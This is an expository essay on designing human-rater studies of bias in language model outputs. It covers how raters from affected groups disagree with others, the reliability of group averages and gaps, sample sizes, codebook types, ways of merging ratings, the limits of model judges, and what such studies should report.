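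Dorn and colleagues had 12 people label the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Three of the labelers were African American and spoke African American English, and the other nine didn't speak it. The speakers generally found more emotion, but in tweets with many features of the dialect, the non-speakers found more disgust. A difference in the groups' general thresholds for labeling emotion can't explain that reversal. The non-speakers' labels also depended more on features of the dialect that involve profanity.

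SpanEmo, a popular program for detecting emotion, made similar mistakes. It wrongly found anger in 25% of the tweets with little dialect and 60% of those with a lot. For the dialect-heavy tweets, "wrongly" means that SpanEmo disagreed with labels from three speakers of the dialect, and a single speaker labelled about a quarter of those tweets. Dorn and colleagues call these labels "silver" rather than gold because so few people can't speak for a whole community.

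A rater's race is also an imperfect predictor of whether they understand a dialect. Sap and colleagues expected white raters to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but found no such difference. In the second study, political conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist.

The best control item here is the same message in general American English. If non-speakers object only to the dialect version, and speakers treat both versions alike, the non-speakers are reacting to the dialect. *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026) includes a study in which native speakers evaluated ChatGPT's responses to different varieties of English, so the judgments came from people who can tell banter from abuse.

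### Humor within a group

A joke that is affectionate among friends can be an insult from a stranger, and a group's own members often disagree about which jokes are acceptable. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected tweets containing slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed. Members of each community labelled 100 texts containing the slur used against them. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

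These figures are imprecise because only 21 people took part. The participants came from networks of people interested in AI, and their lack of training may also have lowered agreement. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a typical member could represent the rest. In interviews with seven of the raters, differences in personal history seemed to explain some of the disagreement.

Chance and colleagues also asked whether people would report each text as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if the author didn't. Chatbots make this question harder because a model belongs to no group. If a deaf user asks for a joke about deafness, one rater may judge the joke as if the user had told it, and another as if a hearing stranger had. A difference between deaf and hearing raters might then come from who they imagine is speaking. Raters' written reasons will often reveal this,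 and telling every rater that a deaf user asked for the joke would remove some of the uncertainty.

### A group that misses bias because it shares it

When everyone on a panel shares a prejudice, the ratings don't differ by group, so agreement between groups doesn't show that an output is harmless. This can happen even if the panel includes the people the output is about, because they can share the prejudice too.

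*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2025) asked 83 people from 15 countries to rate from 1 to 5 how well known various associations were in their region. Raters tended to report positive and neutral associations as better known when these were about their own nationality. People may be less willing to admit that an unflattering stereotype of their own country is familiar. But they may also be answering honestly, since foreigners can hold a stereotype of Colombians that few people in Colombia have heard. Either way, a panel of only Colombians could miss some of the worst stereotypes about them.

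Attitude scales can help if the prejudice varies within the group. If women who reject traditional gender roles see a stereotype in a story and other women don't, a study that reports only the average for women will hide that difference. Swapping group names can expose prejudice even when nobody on the panel sees a problem. Researchers could give some raters a sentence that calls a Colombian applicant unreliable and others the same sentence about a Canadian. If raters call only the Canadian version a stereotype, their answers reveal a double standard they might never admit to.

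### When opponents agree

The largest study of how people perceive political slant, which isn't the same as social bias, shows that agreement can sometimes be better evidence than a difference. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 questions on political subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty to 24 models from eight companies. They asked 10,007 people in the United States to compare the answers and judge their slant, and collected 180,126 judgments, about 18 per person. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, the answers were anonymous.

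*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. People perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which came closest to neutral. They perceived the second-most slant in the models of xAI, which advertises its lack of bias. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

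Agreement between Republicans and Democrats is notable because partisan loyalty should push their judgments apart. If the answers were neutral and people merely saw hostility to their own side, Republicans would have called them left-leaning and Democrats right-leaning. A Democrat who sees a left slant goes against that tendency. Hiding the companies' names also helped, because partisans often judge a source by its reputation. Peterson and Kagalwala (2021) found that Americans hold hostile views of the other party's news outlets even though they rarely encounter them.

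Suppose Republicans place an answer three points to the left of neutral and Democrats place it one point to the left. If loyalty shifts both sides equally, the answer is really two points to the left. If only the Republicans exaggerate, it is one point to the left, and if only the Democrats fail to notice the slant, it is three. We can't tell from the gap which of these is true, but the answer is on the left in all three cases.

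Even so, these judgments don't prove that the answers are slanted. Both parties could be wrong in the same direction, for example if years of hearing that technology companies are liberal have led people to expect liberal answers from any chatbot. Hiding the company's name wouldn't remove that expectation. A Democrat who calls an answer left-leaning may also be recognizing an opinion they share, without thinking the answer is unfair. The Polarization Research Lab nevertheless describes the result as agreement that nearly all models are "significantly biased toward Democratic views", which is a stronger claim than the raters made.

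People's idea of neutrality is also a problem. Hall accepts that a factually correct answer may not seem neutral, and vice versa. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly asked about conflicts between values, which facts alone can't settle, so they doubt that their respondents were mistaking facts for slant. But a position on the death penalty that is neutral in America might look right-wing in a country that abolished it decades ago. Prompting the models to be neutral made people perceive less slant and trust the answers more, but Harrison notes that neutrality can favor the status quo.

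Better evidence comes from checking what an answer contains. One of Alibaba's models said the death penalty should be abolished, and didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Respondents saw that answer as left-leaning, and anyone who reads it can confirm that it takes a side and leaves out common arguments for the other. Tests that don't rely on readers' perceptions can also help. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), who examined seven models, note that recent studies have found a consistent liberal orientation in most commercial ones. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, similarly place 26 models on a political compass. Hall objects that political quizzes don't resemble how people use chatbots. But quizzes and readers' judgments have different weaknesses, so we should be more confident in a left slant when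 both find one.

For social bias, the equivalent would be a story that most disabled raters and most other raters call stereotyped, including people who rarely call anything stereotyped. Researchers can't require such agreement in every case, because a stereotype that only its targets know won't produce it, at least until someone explains the stereotype to the other raters.

### Should the people affected decide?

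Many researchers think the people an output describes have special authority to judge whether it is biased. Weidinger and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise, comparable to a doctor's knowledge of medicine. They add that affected people are more legitimate judges of offense against them. This claim is about who should decide, and it would hold even if outsiders were equally perceptive. Goyal and colleagues similarly ask why an average sample of the population should decide what counts as toxic when the people targeted by the content have to live with the result.

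Some of the evidence supports them. In the *STAR* conversations, raters from the targeted group found hate speech in 50% of the relevant cases and other raters in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, not a significant difference. (*STAR* also gives combined figures for other raters of 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither fits the separate results.) From the raters' explanations, Weidinger and colleagues found that members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, the kind that Maya's story may contain.

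But outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something prejudiced and the model failed to challenge it. Not challenging the user is arguably a fault too, so a panel drawn only from the targeted group could miss it. Giving a group authority also requires its members to share a view, and those in Chance and colleagues' study plainly didn't. Goyal and colleagues concede that members of marginalized communities can be biased against their own communities, and that more research is needed on what to do when groups disagree.

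Other researchers define bias as measurable unequal treatment, which doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions. The multiple-choice test BBQ takes roughly this approach. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (Liu and Chu, 2025) explains that an answer on BBQ counts as biased if it picks out a person when the text doesn't give enough information to do so, whether or not the choice fits the stereotype. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) likewise sets out to measure ideological bias "independent of subjective human evaluations".

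An advantage of this approach is that comparing two emails can reveal bias that no reader could see in one alone. The female founder to whom Grok-4 suggested an equal split of the company had no way of knowing that a man would have got 40%. Her email wasn't insulting, and an all-female panel might have found nothing wrong with it.

Comparing groups, however, would miss a model that wrote demeaning stories about everyone, because it would treat all groups equally. Comparisons also depend on people's earlier judgments about which differences matter and which stereotypes to test. Liu and Chu point out that datasets like BBQ reflect the values of the people who wrote or labelled them. If none of those people has heard of a stereotype, the test won't include it.

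Unequal treatment is therefore the better standard for decisions about money, jobs or the quality of advice, where researchers can compare what each group receives. When the question is what a story means, the people it describes deserve particular attention because they are often the first to notice a pattern, but their majority view can still be wrong. If disabled raters explain that Maya exists only to cheer up her colleagues, other people can reread the story and check. If they then agree, the case against the story no longer depends on who noticed the pattern first. If they still disagree, the difference between the groups may not show that the story is biased, but a company with disabled customers would still want to know about it.

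## Designing a study whose disagreement can be trusted

A study has to show that a gap between disabled raters and other raters would appear again with different people before anyone interprets the gap. Researchers who study group differences can keep Krippendorff's requirement of replicability but apply it to each group's distribution of answers instead of to individual answers. Two disabled raters need not agree, but a fresh sample from the same groups should give roughly the same distributions, such as 70% yes among disabled raters and 30% among everyone else.

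### Repeating a distribution

Small panels can't show whether a gap between groups on a single story will replicate. Suppose 14 of 20 disabled raters and 6 of 20 others say that the Maya story stereotypes disabled people, a gap of 40 percentage points. If researchers repeat the study with 40 new people, the second gap could range from about 0 to 80 points by chance alone. With 200 raters per group in both studies, the range narrows to about 27 to 53 points. Researchers should calculate this range before recruiting the second sample, because if it starts at zero, almost any result would fall within it and seem to confirm the first.

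The new raters should belong to the same groups, but ideally the researchers would recruit them differently. If one charity supplied the disabled raters both times, the gap might recur because of something peculiar to that charity's members.

Cross-kappa, the measure of agreement between groups that Wong and colleagues introduced, can also compare the first panel of disabled raters with the second. In a perfect replication, it equals the agreement within each panel, even if that agreement is only 0.2. Wong and colleagues also suggest having trusted raters, such as linguists or doctors, rate a random sample of the same items. If the original raters agree with each other much more than the trusted raters do, the original raters may have colluded, or the instructions may have made the task too simple. If the original raters agree much less, the instructions may be vague, or the original raters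 may be a more varied group.

A team that can't afford a second sample can randomly split each group in half, calculate every story's gap in each half, and see how well the two sets of gaps correlate. *Who and What?* used a similar split. Splitting is a weaker test than a new sample because the raters in both halves were recruited together and followed the same instructions.

### What averaging does for reliability

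The low alphas in most studies of harmful language describe single raters. An average over many raters is more reliable, because their individual slips and quirks partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts by how much:

reliability of an average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The reliability of one rater, r, is the share of the variation in that person's ratings that reflects raters' shared view of how the items differ. It is close to Krippendorff's alpha with the interval difference function. If r is 0.2, the average of 5 raters has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of 20 has a reliability of 0.83. Reaching 0.8 takes 16 raters, and reaching 0.9 takes 36.

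Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested such predictions on a well-known set of 353 word pairs, which 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning about twenty years earlier. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair and compared them. Agreement was 0.574 between single ratings and 0.940 between averages of 13. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted the whole curve of agreement against the number of ratings averaged.

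In the DICES results, alpha among the 12 Latine women was only 0.238, but the formula gives their average a reliability of about 0.79. For the nine Asian women, whose alpha was 0.073, it gives only about 0.41. Both reliability estimates are approximate because the DICES labels were categories, not scores.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, because the first describes the rating process and the second describes the data that people later use. They know of no similar formula for majority votes. A researcher who publishes majority labels can instead resample the raters many times and check how often each label changes.

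A high reliability for the average doesn't mean that the raters agree, or that they are right.

### Why the gap is less reliable than the averages

A study of group differences depends on the gap between two averages, and the gap can be unreliable even when both averages are solid. If the two groups' averages vary equally from story to story, and their errors are independent, then:

reliability of the gap = (mean reliability − correlation between groups) / (1 − correlation between groups)

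With 20 raters in each group and a single-rater reliability of 0.2, each group's average rating has a reliability of 0.83. If the two groups' averages correlate at 0.75, the difference between them has a reliability of only about 0.33.

To see why, suppose each group's average ratings have a variance of 1 across the stories, of which about 0.83 is real and 0.17 is noise. Most of the real variation is common to both groups, because disabled and other raters all object to the worst stories and accept the blandest. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes this shared variation, but the noise doesn't cancel because the groups consist of different people. With a correlation of 0.75 between the two groups' averages, the gap has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.75), or 0.5, of which about 0.33 is noise and 0.17 is real.

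Two thirds of the variation in the gap from story to story would then be due to chance. If the average gap is zero and one story has a gap of 40 points, we should expect that story to have a gap of about 13 points in a fresh sample.

In the DICES data, the formula gives both the men's and the women's average ratings a reliability of about 0.92. But the corrected correlation between the two groups was about 1, so the gap between their averages has a reliability of roughly zero. By contrast, when raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur judged contentment in the facial-expression videos, they agreed with others in their own city but not with those in the other city, so even one rater from each city would give a gap with a reliability of about 0.56.

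The number of raters a study needs therefore depends on how similar the groups really are. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, a gap reliability of 0.8 requires 16/(1 − ρ) raters in each group, where ρ is the correlation between the groups' averages after removing noise:

| Correlation between groups without noise | Raters needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 64 |
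| 0.9 | 160 |

The last row matches the example with 20 raters, because when the averages have a reliability of 0.83, an observed correlation of 0.75 between them implies a real correlation of 0.9. Measuring each story's gap well would take eight times as many people.

Studying a kind of story takes far fewer raters than studying a single story. Researchers could collect 25 stories in which a disabled character exists to inspire others and 25 similar stories without that device. If the same 20 raters per group judge all 50, the difference between the two average gaps has a standard error of about four or five points, or slightly more if individuals react to the device differently. The gap for any one story, such as Maya's, would have a standard error of about 16 points, too large to support much of a conclusion about that story. But the study could show whether disabled raters object more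 to stories like hers.

Adding more stories doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few raters. Suppose people's personal rates of answering yes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 20 raters in each group, the overall gap between the groups will have a standard error of nearly five points even if everyone rates a thousand stories, and only adding raters can reduce it.

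### How many ratings a repeatable evaluation needs

Recent work on sample sizes mostly concerns comparisons between models, not between groups of raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) fitted a simulation to real ratings and created two artificial models, one that answered as people did and one with slightly distorted answers. It then tested how much data it took to tell the two apart. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, a measure based on average ratings needed at least 25 raters per item.

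*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for categorical ratings. In each of five datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. The best plan depended on the measure. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) reports that, for DICES, comparing the models' majority labels with people's took 1,000 ratings, with one rater per conversation. Comparing whole distributions took 500 ratings, with 80 raters per conversation.

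Those 500 ratings cover only about six conversations, though. Six may be enough to detect a model that is 30% random noise, as the worse model was in this test, but six stories are too few to survey stereotypes of disability, race, religion and age.

Both simulations also treated every rating as coming from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They built artificial studies by repeatedly drawing items and raters from three real datasets. In one version, they drew raters separately for each item, so a rater's strictness didn't carry over to the next item. In the more realistic versions, they kept each rater's answers together, either across the whole dataset or across a batch of items that the same people had rated.

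Keeping the answers together made the results less certain. For toxicity comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures and to 1,000 on three others. For DICES, 1,000 ratings were still enough to compare average distributions, but the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100, the highest tested. When the worse model had 20% of its answers scrambled instead of 30%, 50,000 ratings were not enough to separate the models by accuracy against the majority label, while comparing distributions required 2,500.

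These are probably optimistic figures, because Pandita and colleagues report the best number of raters for each budget after trying many.

Whether a study needs more items or more raters depends on what it measures. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents. A ranking depends on each system's overall score, so variety among the documents matters more than precision about any one document. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for researchers who want to match a majority vote, and more raters for those who want to capture the range of opinion.

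A study of group differences belongs with the second kind because it needs the range of opinion within every group. Nobody has yet published comparable figures for such a study. Pandita and colleagues leave demographic groups to future work, so the formula for gaps is the better guide for now.

### Prescriptive and descriptive codebooks

More raters won't help if they are answering different questions. Röttger and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that researchers should decide in advance whether raters will apply one definition, even if they don't share it (a prescriptive codebook), or give their own view (a descriptive codebook).

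| | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | "Is the disabled character there mainly to make others feel better about their lives?" | "In your own view, does this story demean disabled people?" |
| What disagreement usually means | A rater slipped, or the codebook is unclear | People hold different views, or a rater slipped |
| Role of alpha | A test that the data should pass | A description of how far opinions vary |
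| What must recur with new raters | The labels | The distribution in each group |

Content analysts' alpha limits of 0.667 and 0.800 make sense for a prescriptive codebook. If disabled raters and other raters still differ after training, the team should find out which instruction they read differently. For a descriptive codebook, an alpha of 0.2 is no reason to throw the data away. The team should report the reliability of each group's average and of the gap between groups.

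When a codebook asks about stereotyping without defining it, as the one in the Maya study does, disagreement between groups is ambiguous. They may disagree about the story or only about what "stereotyping" means. A study can avoid that ambiguity by asking both questions in the table. If the groups agree about Maya's role but disagree about whether the story is demeaning, they differ in how they judge that role.

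Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use Potter and Levine-Donnerstein's kinds of content to decide which disagreement to keep. They treat disagreement about manifest content as noise to remove, and keep disagreement about latent content. In one of their examples, raters decide whether a sentence is religious speech that expresses an opinion. "Easter is a Christian holiday" should cause little disagreement. A remark about the misery in some men's eyes that ends with "Bless them!" should cause more, and they expect raters to divide according to where they live and who they are.

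They also retell a warning from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein about forcing a definition on such a task. Researchers at UCLA sorted television programs by type of violence and concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

A descriptive codebook still needs careful instructions, because people get tired and misread questions even when the questions are about their own opinions. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks, practice rounds and a small pilot study in which the team checks whether clearer wording would remove each disagreement. In a descriptive study, the practice rounds should cover only how the scale works, because feedback such as "most people would call this one harmless" teaches raters someone else's view.

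### Four ways to merge the same ratings

Even a well-designed study can lose a group difference when it merges the ratings. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to introduce a new colleague in the company newsletter, and the model writes:

> Tom has been deaf since birth, but you'd never know it!

Twenty deaf people and 80 hearing people rate how demeaning this is:

| Rating | Deaf raters | Hearing raters | Everyone |
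|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all) | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 (extremely) | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The study could summarize these 100 ratings in several ways:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, counting 4 and 5 as demeaning | Not demeaning, by 74 to 26 |
| Group averages | 3.75 for deaf raters, 1.90 for hearing raters |
| Most concerned group's score | 3.75 |
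| Full distribution | The ten counts for the two groups |

The majority vote is the easiest result to repeat. Another panel with the same mix of people would almost certainly reach the same verdict, because 26% is far below half. But it hides the fact that 70% of deaf raters gave the sentence a 4 or 5.

Half of the deaf raters chose the top of the scale and a fifth chose the bottom. The group averages show the difference between groups, but a reader who saw only the averages would think deaf raters found the sentence fairly demeaning. The deaf raters' average is also imprecise, since a second panel of 20 deaf raters could easily give one anywhere from 2.8 to 4.7.

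Using the most concerned group's score suits a company that would rather rewrite a harmless sentence than publish an insulting one. However, this method selects the most extreme result, and small groups produce extreme results by chance. If a study compared ten groups of 20 people who all held the same views, with ratings as varied as those of the deaf raters here, the highest group average would typically be about half a point too high. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the group before they see the ratings, and for this sentence the obvious choice would be deaf people.

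It is best to publish the full distribution, because readers can calculate the other three results from it but can't reconstruct it from them. A company still needs a rule for deciding whether to change the newsletter, and it should choose that rule in advance. If raters could also mark every answer they found reasonable, the distribution would show which of them held their view firmly.

### Replacing raters with a model

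Hundreds of raters per group are expensive, so many teams will be tempted to use a much cheaper model judge instead. When groups disagree, however, the model's ratings may match the majority group's.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models judged the toxicity of social media posts and Wikipedia comments, the offensiveness of other comments, and the politeness of emails. Using three prompts per task, the models produced 75,223 labels. The researchers then tested which factors predicted whether a model would give the same label as a particular person: the person's gender, race (where recorded) and education, the model, the prompt, and the item's difficulty. They measured difficulty by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives an item the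 same label and rises as the labels spread out.

Difficulty predicted agreement far better than any rater characteristic did. The demographic effects were small, with estimated probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Their direction also varied by task: the models agreed more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters about the toxicity of social media posts. Leaving difficulty out of the analysis barely changed the demographic results.

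The main result follows partly from arithmetic. If ten people split five to five, a judge that gives one label can agree with only five of them, whichever label it gives, whereas it can agree with nine if they split nine to one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and note that high entropy can reflect real differences of opinion as well as difficulty.

Their evidence on demographics is more useful, but it concerns averages over whole datasets. Suppose deaf and hearing raters give opposite answers on 40 outputs, 20 of which are about deafness. A judge that agreed with hearing raters on those 20 and with deaf raters on the other 20 would agree with each group half the time. It would look fair on average, even though it disagreed with deaf raters on every output about deafness. Brown and colleagues also reduced race to white and non-white and gender to men and everyone else, which could hide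 differences between smaller groups. Their conclusion that researchers needn't worry much about underrepresenting particular groups is therefore stronger than the test supports. The three models are also well behind current ones.

A team that uses a model judge should check it against each group separately, on the kinds of output where the groups differ. It should also compare the judge with the distribution of people's answers, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) does for panels of model judges. Predicting a distribution can be easier than imitating individuals. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's labels for how two sentences relate, such as by cause or contrast. With 17 categories, a model trained on the distribution of labels predicted that distribution better than one trained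 to imitate each rater, but with five, neither was clearly better. People's disagreements on this task come mostly from its difficulty, so the result may not carry over to social bias.

A model can't supply the fresh sample that replication requires. Running one judge a hundred times shows how much its own answers vary, not how much deaf people's answers vary. Telling it to answer as a deaf person doesn't solve this. Brown and colleagues cite research in which models given such personas produced stereotyped answers and expressed political opinions that varied less than those of the real population.

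### What to report

A study that presents a group difference as evidence about a model's outputs should publish:

- the full codebook, and whether it is prescriptive or descriptive
- how the team chose the outputs, including any it added because it suspected bias
- how many raters came from each group, how the team recruited and trained them, and which groups it planned to compare before seeing the data
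- every label with an anonymous rater number, as far as privacy allows, or at least each group's distribution of answers for each output
- alpha within each group, with its difference function and confidence interval, along with agreement between groups and each group's rate of yes answers
- the reliability of the group averages and, separately, of the gaps
- how often raters gave the same answer when asked again
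- whether the gaps recurred in a fresh sample, and what range the team had predicted
- any rule for merging labels, and when the team chose it
- which other explanations of the gap the team tested
- for a model judge, the version, the prompt, the number of runs, and its agreement with each group on each kind of output
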